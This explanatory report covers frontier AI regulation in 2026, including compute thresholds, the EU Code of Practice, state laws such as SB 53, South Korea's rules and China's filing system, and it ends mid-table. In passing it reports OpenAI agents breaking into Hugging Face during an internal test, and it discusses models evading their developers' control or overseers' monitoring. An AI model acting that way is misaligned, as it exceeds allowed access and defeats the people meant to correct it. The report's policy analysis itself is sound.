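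Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is harder to verify and rests mainly on Bessent's account. In Chinese state media, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying only that AI should always remain under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. The two governments are willing to talk about accidents, but neither has yet changed a national rule on frontier models because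 of the dialogue.

### Calls for a new international body

Other countries want an institution with a wider membership. On 22 September 2026, Canada, Germany, South Africa and 17 others issued a joint statement at the UN that referred to AI systems breaking into real computers. They asked members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring countries together when models reach certain capabilities. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

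The German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, would like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. Canada proposes a Technology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that the Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would evaluate models before release. That is more ambitious than the role of the Financial Stability Board, which depends on national regulators to carry out its recommendations. Those regulators already have power over their banks, but the AI board would need access to models from companies based mostly in the US and China, and its recommendations would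 have little force if those governments ignored them.

The European Commission renewed its push for a global agreement after the US midterm elections, hoping Trump's losses would make one easier to reach. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opportunity to work with Congress but expects it to take time, according to Uuk. Congress could require American developers to cooperate with an international body, though Trump could veto such a law. His ambassador to the EU said in September that the US wanted to work with Europe on AI but would not let regulation stop American companies from outpacing China.

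Some researchers at Chatham House had argued that real coordination would become possible only after an AI crisis that crossed borders. The events of 2026 only partly fit this view. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, many more governments called for international rules. The US agreed to a channel with China but did not accept a body that could set standards for US companies.

Canada now says its planned global safety board is urgently needed. On 3 December, days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its own systems, reporters asked AI minister Solomon whether the board would definitely go ahead. He did not answer directly and said only that Canada was working with its allies, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

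## Which models and companies the frontier rules cover

A board like the one Canada proposes would first have to decide which models to examine. Countries with rules on frontier models have already decided this, and most start with the amount of compute used to train a model.

| Place | Training compute | Other conditions | Role of the authorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | More than 10^25 operations | None for the presumption of systemic risk | The Commission can add or release individual models |
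| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | California officials recommend changes to the definition every year |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 | Cutting-edge technology and a risk of serious, widespread harm | The science minister publishes further criteria |
| China | No threshold | The service is open to the public | Officials assess and register services |

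### How each test works

The EU has two compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. This is only guidance, so a model above the threshold may fall outside the rules if it has a single narrow use. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches the most advanced models and therefore carries systemic risk.

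A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Open-source developers are exempt from some paperwork unless their model carries systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

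California's threshold is ten times higher. Under SB 53, as published in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model must also be a *foundation model*, meaning one trained on broad data and designed for general output and many tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather would not qualify, however much compute its training used. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold.

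The first version of New York's law also required that the compute cost more than $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final version uses California's test instead, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The law covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, wherever the companies are based, but exempts some academic research. Illinois uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Its law takes effect on the same day as New York's, 1 January 2027, but many of the duties start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

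South Korea's threshold is almost the same as California's, but a model must meet all three conditions in the table. Eichen's *A window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* and some other English accounts give the threshold in operations per second, but it measures the total number of operations. The draft government decree let the science minister publish criteria that narrow the category further, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*.

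In China, even a small chatbot may need a filing if the public can use it.

### Estimating a model's compute

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, using a common rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only that fraction is included in N.

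Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token (N = 10^11) and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens (D = 2×10^13). Training it takes C = 6 × 10^11 × 2×10^13 = 1.2×10^25 operations. The EU presumes that this model carries systemic risk, but California doesn't classify it as a frontier model. A second model with N = 4×10^11 and D = 5×10^13 needs 1.2×10^26 operations, which exceeds both thresholds. It also meets South Korea's compute condition, though not necessarily the other two.

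The formula covers only the main training run. The US state laws also count any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes that the developer makes. If a company uses 9×10^25 operations for the main run and 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the model crosses the threshold.

In August 2026, South Korea proposed detailed rules for counting training compute. The draft counts all computing related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but lets a company leave out work that did not really contribute to the model's performance. BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objects that the draft does not define a real contribution. Two companies could therefore treat the same failed experiment differently. The accompanying guidelines allow companies to estimate compute from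 theory, statistics or hardware logs, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The formula above uses the first method.

### What changes with revenue

The three US states use revenue to decide how much a frontier developer has to do. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The table shows California's main duties for two companies that each release the second model from the example.

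| Duty in California | Revenue of $400 million | Revenue of $600 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish basic facts about the model at release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Summarise risk assessments and their results at release | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

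The smaller company has to publish details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to publish anything about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. It would also avoid registration in New York and annual audits in Illinois. In the EU, both companies would have the same duties for this model, because the presumption of systemic risk does not depend on revenue.

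California's legislature used a revenue test to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of what a developer can afford. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but sells almost nothing would count as small unless it belongs to a larger group. Because the test covers all revenue, a retailer could count as a large frontier developer if it trained a big enough model.

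### When a company changes someone else's model

Many companies take a model whose weights are public and train it further. In the EU, such a company can become a provider itself if the further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Its duties then cover only the modification, so it does not have to document the whole model. The threshold is indicative, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the change must also make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

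A third of the first example model's training compute is 4×10^24 operations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Fine-tuning all of that model's parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6×10^20 operations, or 0.005 percent of the original compute. A company would need almost 7 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If a company cannot know or estimate the compute behind a model with systemic risk, its threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer, whose later versions the guidelines treat as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

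California's rule, SB 53, is less clear. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks what would happen if Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer service. He says the law seems to count the compute from the original training as well, so Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer if the total exceeded 10^26 operations. Neither Airbnb nor the state could easily check the total, because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used.

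Airbnb could reasonably argue that it isn't a frontier developer, because the law's definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and Airbnb would have used only a tiny part of the total. But if that reading is right, a company could take a powerful open-weight model, make it more dangerous with a little training, and have no duties under SB 53. Curl suggests counting all the compute but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, still listed which companies to cover among California's open questions in November 2026.

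Companies that only use, host or build an app on someone else's model are not frontier developers under New York's rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Under the South Korean draft, a company takes on all the safety duties if its substantial modification of a model brings that model within the law. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and another adds 2×10^25. If the model meets the other two conditions, the second company would be fully responsible in South Korea, and the first would have no duties under this part of the law. In the EU, the first company would normally remain the only provider, because the second used less than a third of the original compute. In California, who is responsible depends on the disputed reading of SB 53.

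BSA points out that the draft gives the most work to the second company, which knows less about the model because it usually cannot see the original training data or test results. BSA's members would benefit from lighter duties, but the objection is sound. BSA asks South Korea to limit the second company's duties to the risks its own changes create, much as the EU does.

### The case against compute thresholds

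The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute predicts capability less well as better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold reduction takes log 10 / log r years, which is about 2.1 years for r = 3 and 1.3 years for r = 6. A developer could then match a model trained today with 1.2×10^26 operations using only 1.2×10^25, and stay outside California's law.

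Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes the same objection using a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. At that rate, the gap would take nearly four and a half years to close, which is still quick for a number written into a statute.

A fixed compute threshold can keep catching the newest and most capable models because the leading companies keep increasing the compute they use, but it misses companies that reach the same abilities later with less compute. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the law. If the danger is that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the tenth model able to do so may be as dangerous as the first. The California legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

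*Distillation* makes the problem worse because a developer can train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less compute. Curl warns that a company could train a large teacher and release only a student below the threshold. In California, the company would still be a frontier developer because it had trained the teacher, but it might not have to publish a report on the student. Another company that trained its own model on the teacher's answers could escape the law entirely.

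New York's first version explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. New York dropped that rule when it adopted California's definition. Curl suggests that California may have to count the teacher model's compute too, although outsiders would often struggle to find out which teacher a developer had used, let alone its compute.

The thresholds also don't count the computation a model uses to answer, even though more of it helped models get further in UK AISI's simulated attacks. The first example model uses about 2×10^11 operations to produce a token, so a million tokens of reasoning take about 2×10^17 operations, a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it.

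### Why legislators still use compute

One reason for using compute to decide which models are covered, as with the US order of 2023, is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training ends, when the model's final abilities are still unknown. The developer can also calculate compute easily from its own records, while a thorough test for dangerous abilities takes experts, time and access to the model. If a law covered only models with dangerous abilities, someone would have to test every model first, and a developer that wanted to avoid coverage would have little reason to test thoroughly.

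Compute therefore works best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The EU uses it this way, since its legal standard for systemic risk is capability and the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that the provider can challenge. SB 53 has no similar procedure, so California officials cannot designate a dangerous model below 10^26 or exempt a harmless one above it. But the EU's flexibility also means that companies below the threshold cannot be sure they will stay outside the rules.

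Only people with access to a company's records can easily check how much compute it used to train a model. When a company discloses nothing, as with Qwen, regulators and researchers have to rely on estimates. Schwab and colleagues used such estimates to conclude that neither Mistral in France nor Cohere in Canada had trained a model above 10^26 operations by July 2026.

The thresholds can also change. The Commission must adjust the EU thresholds when technology requires it. In California, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The legislature would have to amend the law to change them, although Curl writes that the department can update them itself. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, how simple the test is,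 and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour a measure like compute over a test of capability.

### Capability and spending as alternatives

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) calls South Korea's compute threshold blunt and recommends oversight based on performance. This would match the risk more closely, because the rules would cover a small model that could plan a cyberattack but not a large harmless one. But officials would have to decide which abilities matter and how to test for them, then update the tests as models improve. BSA, which takes part in a government working group on South Korea's law, expects the group to review whether compute is still the right measure.

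Anthropic would keep a test for very large models but change how the law measures the developer. Under the framework behind its draft federal bill, a developer would be covered if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would fix two problems with the state laws, which count revenue from outside AI, such as holiday bookings, and treat a laboratory with a large research budget but few sales as small.

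A spending threshold is less effective at covering models made through efficient training or distillation. A company that copied a leading model's abilities for $20 million could stay below both of Anthropic's amounts, and its model might not be large enough to qualify anyway. New York's old limit of $100 million in compute costs was also weak because the same money buys more operations as computing gets cheaper, so models can become more powerful and still stay under the limit. The law could cover such models by letting officials designate them after testing, as the EU does, but someone would have to notice them first.

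## What developers must test and publish before release

The second example model in the previous section took 1.2×10^26 operations to train, which is above every compute threshold in these laws. Suppose the model also meets South Korea's two other conditions, and its developer earned $600 million last year and plans to release it worldwide on 1 June 2027.

In the EU, the developer must test the model for severe risks and send the results to a regulator. California and New York require the developer to publish a plan for managing such risks, follow it and summarise the results, but let the developer choose the tests and decide which results are good enough. Illinois will do the same from 2028. In South Korea, the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks and report to the science ministry.

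### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack. The article doesn't specify particular tests, but there is more detail in the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts spent nine months drafting for the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. When the chapter came out in July 2025, CSET called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

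The first deadlines come long before release. A company that decides on 4 January 2027 to train a model of this size already knows that the model will pass the EU threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 18 January. Under the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the company must finalise its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, so by 15 February at the latest. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must also be final at least two weeks before release, but this only matters to a company that releases a model less than six weeks after notifying the Commission.

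In the framework, the company sets out *systemic risk tiers*, which are levels of risk with the safeguards each would require. It must justify where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. According to a comparison of several countries' rules in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the tiers must be based on abilities the company can measure, and at least one must describe abilities that current models don't have yet. The company also estimates when it will build a model that reaches a higher tier than its existing models.

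While it is still training the model, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example whenever training compute has doubled. Before release, it has to carry out a full assessment that covers at least four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

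The company must also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios for each one it finds. In one scenario for biological weapons, a student with no laboratory experience might ask the model how to grow a dangerous virus. The company would find out how much the student could already learn from the internet or other models. It would then test its own model, work out the steps the student would need to get from the model's answers to an attack, and estimate how likely and how harmful that attack would be.

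Finally, the company compares its estimate with the tiers in its framework. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about growing viruses, and repeats the assessment from the beginning. The assessment should also consider the software that people may connect to the model and the computing power it may use to answer, which the EU's compute threshold does not account for.

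Signatories normally also need independent external evaluators. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions, one for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator and one for models that are "similarly safe" to a model already shown to comply with the Code. The second exception depends partly on whether the two models perform about as well on benchmarks, so it could cover a small update but probably not a model much more capable than any before it, for which an outside test would be most useful.

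BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the company must then send the AI Office a model report before release, covering how it identified, analysed and reduced the risks. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the company can release the model. The public sees less than the AI Office, because signatories only have to publish summaries of the framework and model report, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

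### Developers that do not sign the Code

In July 2025, Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that has not signed must still meet the duties in Article 55, but it can use other suitable methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's guidelines suggest that such a company compare its measures with those in the Code and explain any gaps. It can also expect more requests for information than a signatory would get.

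If Meta did not use risk tiers, it would have to show that it had another sound way of deciding whether a risk was acceptable. This lets a company develop a better method, but it takes more work and makes it less certain that the Commission will agree. Signing the Code doesn't guarantee compliance either. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

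### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording. All of them cover *catastrophic risk*, which California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

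- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This list is narrower than the EU's. It leaves out manipulation and seems to leave out many cyberattacks. If a criminal gang used a model to shut down hospitals and directed every step, the model would be acting under human oversight, so on a plain reading the state laws would not cover this risk, though the EU Code would. A court might read the state laws differently if the gang gave a single order and the model did the rest.

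#### The published framework

A large developer must publish on its website a framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one (New York State Senate, 2026).

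A company might meet California's requirement by writing "we may invite outside experts to test some models", while New York could expect it to say which models and when. New York's new AI office can also require further reports or publications without a new law. Illinois doesn't require a framework until 1 January 2028.

None of the three laws sets the score at which a model counts as dangerous. Suppose two companies give their models the same virology test, and both models score 60 percent. One company's framework treats any score above 50 percent as dangerous, while the other's sets the threshold at 80 percent. The first company has to add safeguards, but the second can release its model as it is, and both comply with the law. If the first company skipped its safeguards, the state could penalise it, even though it would have done no less than the second. In the EU, the second company would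 at least have to justify its 80 percent threshold to the AI Office.

A company can also change its framework, but it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The developer in the example could raise its threshold from 50 to 80 percent on 20 May, release the model on 1 June and publish the new framework as late as 19 June. A reader might notice the change earlier in the model report, but only if the summary of the tests mentioned the threshold.

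#### The model report

The company must publish the model report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed model. It may release both at once, so outsiders may have no time to read the report before people start using the model. The company defines in its own framework when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It doesn't have to use outside evaluators, so it could write that none took part. An existing system card is enough if it contains the required information. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also calls for the summaries to be machine-readable so that people can check companies' claims more easily. That provision is in the engrossed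 bill, which predates the governor's signature.

Companies can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as is safe, and keep the full version for five years. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

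A company does not have to publish the report while it is sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it. The example developer could therefore send the model to UK AISI in April without publishing anything. But giving the model to ten banks for everyday use would count as a release, even though the public had no access.

New York adds a licence-like requirement: from January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. The company must also pay a share of the office's running costs.

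#### Why the state laws set no standard of their own

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes SB 53 as much narrower than that bill. New York also dropped audits from its law, according to MultiState, although Illinois will require them.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills did not become law and that the enacted ones require roughly what companies already do. A company that already had a safety framework and published system cards could comply by filling some gaps, without changing how it decides whether to release a model.

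One document can also meet most of the requirements in both Europe and the US. METR, a US nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote a framework for an imaginary company, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. A company could do the same, giving the AI Office the full text and publishing a version with the sensitive parts removed.

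### Models that only the developer's staff use

A model can cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. All three state laws therefore require large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and due every three months unless the company has another reasonable schedule. In California, the company only has to inform the state of that schedule, while in New York the office has to agree to it.

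The summaries can arrive too late to prevent harm. According to National Law Review, they are due in New York within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If the example developer's staff started using the model in April 2027, the first summary covering that use would be due on 30 July, almost two months after release.

It is also unclear how much the company has to assess. It must send a summary of "any assessment", so a company that has done little assessment can send very little. However, its published framework must describe how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and software that monitor it. If a company promised a monthly assessment in its framework, it would have to carry it out.

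In the EU, signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, and the quick tests during training cover part of the period when only staff use the model. But the full assessment and the model report are due only before the company puts the model on the market. A company that kept its most capable model for its own research might never have to complete either.

### South Korea

South Korea requires the developer of a model above the threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The developer must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and must report to the science ministry on how it has carried out these duties. The law does not require it to publish a framework or a model report.

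South Korea's law may not require the company to test the model itself, but the ministry can make the duty more specific through its guidelines. When the law took effect in January 2026, the ministry said it would not fine companies for at least a year. This gave companies time to adjust, but we can learn little from 2026 about how strictly South Korea will enforce the rules.

### The rules compared

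| Place | Risks named | Who decides what is acceptable | Due by release | What the public sees | Internal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, for companies that signed the Code | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and others the company finds | The company, which must justify its choice to the AI Office | Framework, full assessment and model report | Summaries, where they help with systemic risks | Partly, through tests during development |
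| California | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, evading control | The company | Framework and model report | Both documents, with redactions | Confidential summaries to the state |
| New York, from January 2027 | Same as California | The company, which must describe its approach in detail | Framework, model report and registration | Same as California, and a list of registered developers | Confidential summaries to the state |
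| Illinois, from January 2027 | Same as California | The company | Model report and registration; framework from 2028 | Same as California, and redacted audit reports from 2028 | Confidential summaries to the state |
| South Korea | Harm to infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability | The company, under ministry guidelines | Risk assessment, which continues after release | No document required | No separate duty |

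### Evidence on compliance so far

There is little public evidence on how well companies comply. In December 2026, California's law was less than a year old, New York's and Illinois's had not taken effect, and the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. Early in 2026, California had not yet released its official reporting system, so companies had to use contact details on a website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

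The Carnegie Endowment's report of November 2026, by Ziosi and others, still treats California as just starting to implement its law. The choices it describes include how detailed the frameworks should be. The report also argues that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The contributors know the subject well, but some have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, which the law affects, or the California office that receives companies' reports.

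The best independent review of the frameworks is still by Stelling and colleagues, who gave them a median score of 18 percent. It appeared in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show what the law has achieved, but it does give researchers a baseline. If the same reviewers scored the 2027 frameworks on the same criteria, a large increase would suggest that the laws had helped, though companies might also have improved for other reasons. A low score would not prove that a company had broken the law, because SB 53 requires companies to address ten topics but not to address them well.

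Early evidence from Europe isn't encouraging. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software. LawAI thinks this may be partly because it is unclear which incidents the Act covers. OpenAI may therefore not have broken any rule, but the AI Office still missed information it could have used.

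Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published its framework and model report on time, but they would struggle to tell whether it ran its tests properly or left out a bad result. They never see the summaries on internal use. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

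### Whether developers should set their own standards

SB 53 is based on "trust but verify", a principle from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the governor. Ziosi and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, explain that AI companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better laws.

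Critics reply that California trusts developers more than it checks them. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A company that has spent billions on a model has an obvious reason to set a threshold the model will not reach, or to interpret an unclear test result in its own favour.

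Carnegie's claim that the state can verify what companies say is compatible with the advocacy group's claim that the state has no systematic way to do so. California's attorney general can sue a company that lies about its tests or breaks its own framework, and the unredacted documents that companies must keep could serve as evidence. But SB 53 doesn't provide for regular inspections, so the state mostly has to suspect a problem before it looks for one. A whistleblower could raise that suspicion if the company had hidden a bad result, but might have nothing to reveal if the company had never run the right test.

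The main argument for letting companies choose their tests is that any test written into law would soon be out of date. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. If a legislature had decided then to ban any model that could, the law would have blocked Claude Mythos Preview a year later, even for organisations that wanted to use it to find flaws in their own software. The legislature would have had to change the law or keep one of the most capable models off the market because of a single test. A company can also train its model to do well on a fixed test without making the model safer in general.

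This is a strong argument against putting particular tests in a statute, but a weaker one against public standards. The EU requires companies to evaluate their models but doesn't specify the tests, and it expects their methods to keep up with the state of the art. A regulator could also publish a list of tests and update it every few months. Or it could set the level of risk that society will accept and leave companies to show that they stay below it. A better test would not make that limit outdated, but the limit would only work if tests could measure the risk well enough.

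The EU's approach only partly solves the problem, because signatories still choose their own risk tiers. If every company chose lenient ones, the state of the art would be lenient too. But in the EU, a regulator, the AI Office, sees the full reasoning and can compare it across companies. If one company treated a score of 50 percent on a virology test as dangerous and another only 80 percent, the office could ask the second company why.

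California may now go further than the EU. Governor Newsom had said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. On 18 November 2026, he released expert recommendations that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that companies would also need independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment.

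These are proposals for new legislation (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*), and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor and the legislature will have to decide who writes the standards and how often they change. If every update needed a new law, California would run into the problem that SB 53's supporters wanted to avoid.

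## China's security assessment and filing before launch

China already sets pass marks that AI services must meet before launch, so California would be following it in this respect. But China's tests mostly concern what a chatbot writes, rather than whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

The duty comes from the Interim Measures of 2023, which apply to generative AI services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). These are services that could influence what many people think or bring them together to act. A chatbot that anyone can ask about the news would clearly qualify, while a tool that only removes photo backgrounds might not.

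### From self-assessment to the public register

The company first tests its own service. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, told companies in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) to submit the resulting report when they file. A company files with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the national office completes the filing. The company must also file its algorithm with the national office, a combination that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. A shopping site that uses AI only to recommend products needs just the algorithm filing.

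The national standard is meant as a reference for the authorities and outside evaluators as well as for companies. Testers following it type questions into the service, inspect training records and interview staff, so officials can check the company's report by repeating its tests with their own questions.

A company that connects its app to a model already on file only has to register the app with the local office. For example, a travel agency that adds Alibaba's Qwen to its booking app would follow this process. It must then show users the model's name and filing number.

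The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of the services that have completed the process. The latest is *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November. The table combines that list with the August count from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) and the 2025 figures from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The figures in the 2024 row are the totals at the end of 2025 minus the additions made during 2025.

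| End of | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The regulator completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. ABC Color points out that one company can file several services, so these figures are not counts of models or companies. The notice also leaves out services that failed or whose providers gave up, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

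The notice also doesn't give a typical duration, but Apple's filing may have taken more than a year. According to IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026), Apple completed the filing for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones, on 8 July 2026. The filing number contains the digits 20250616. If they are the date on which the Shanghai office accepted the application, the process took almost 13 months. Apple's case may well have been slower than most, because it is a foreign company and was combining its own system with Alibaba's. Even so, 13 months would be much longer than the "few days or a few weeks" that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants for reviews in the US, as Carvao reports.

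Providers of AI companions and other human-like chatbots must assess each service and report to the provincial office before launch, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

The authorities also look for services that skip the procedure. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a national campaign in 2025 targeted unfiled models, among other things, and by June platforms working with the Shanghai regulator had taken more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents offline.

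### What the standard tests

The current test is in GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but according to its introduction, it supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would have to convince the regulator some other way.

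The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism, pornography, harmful false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
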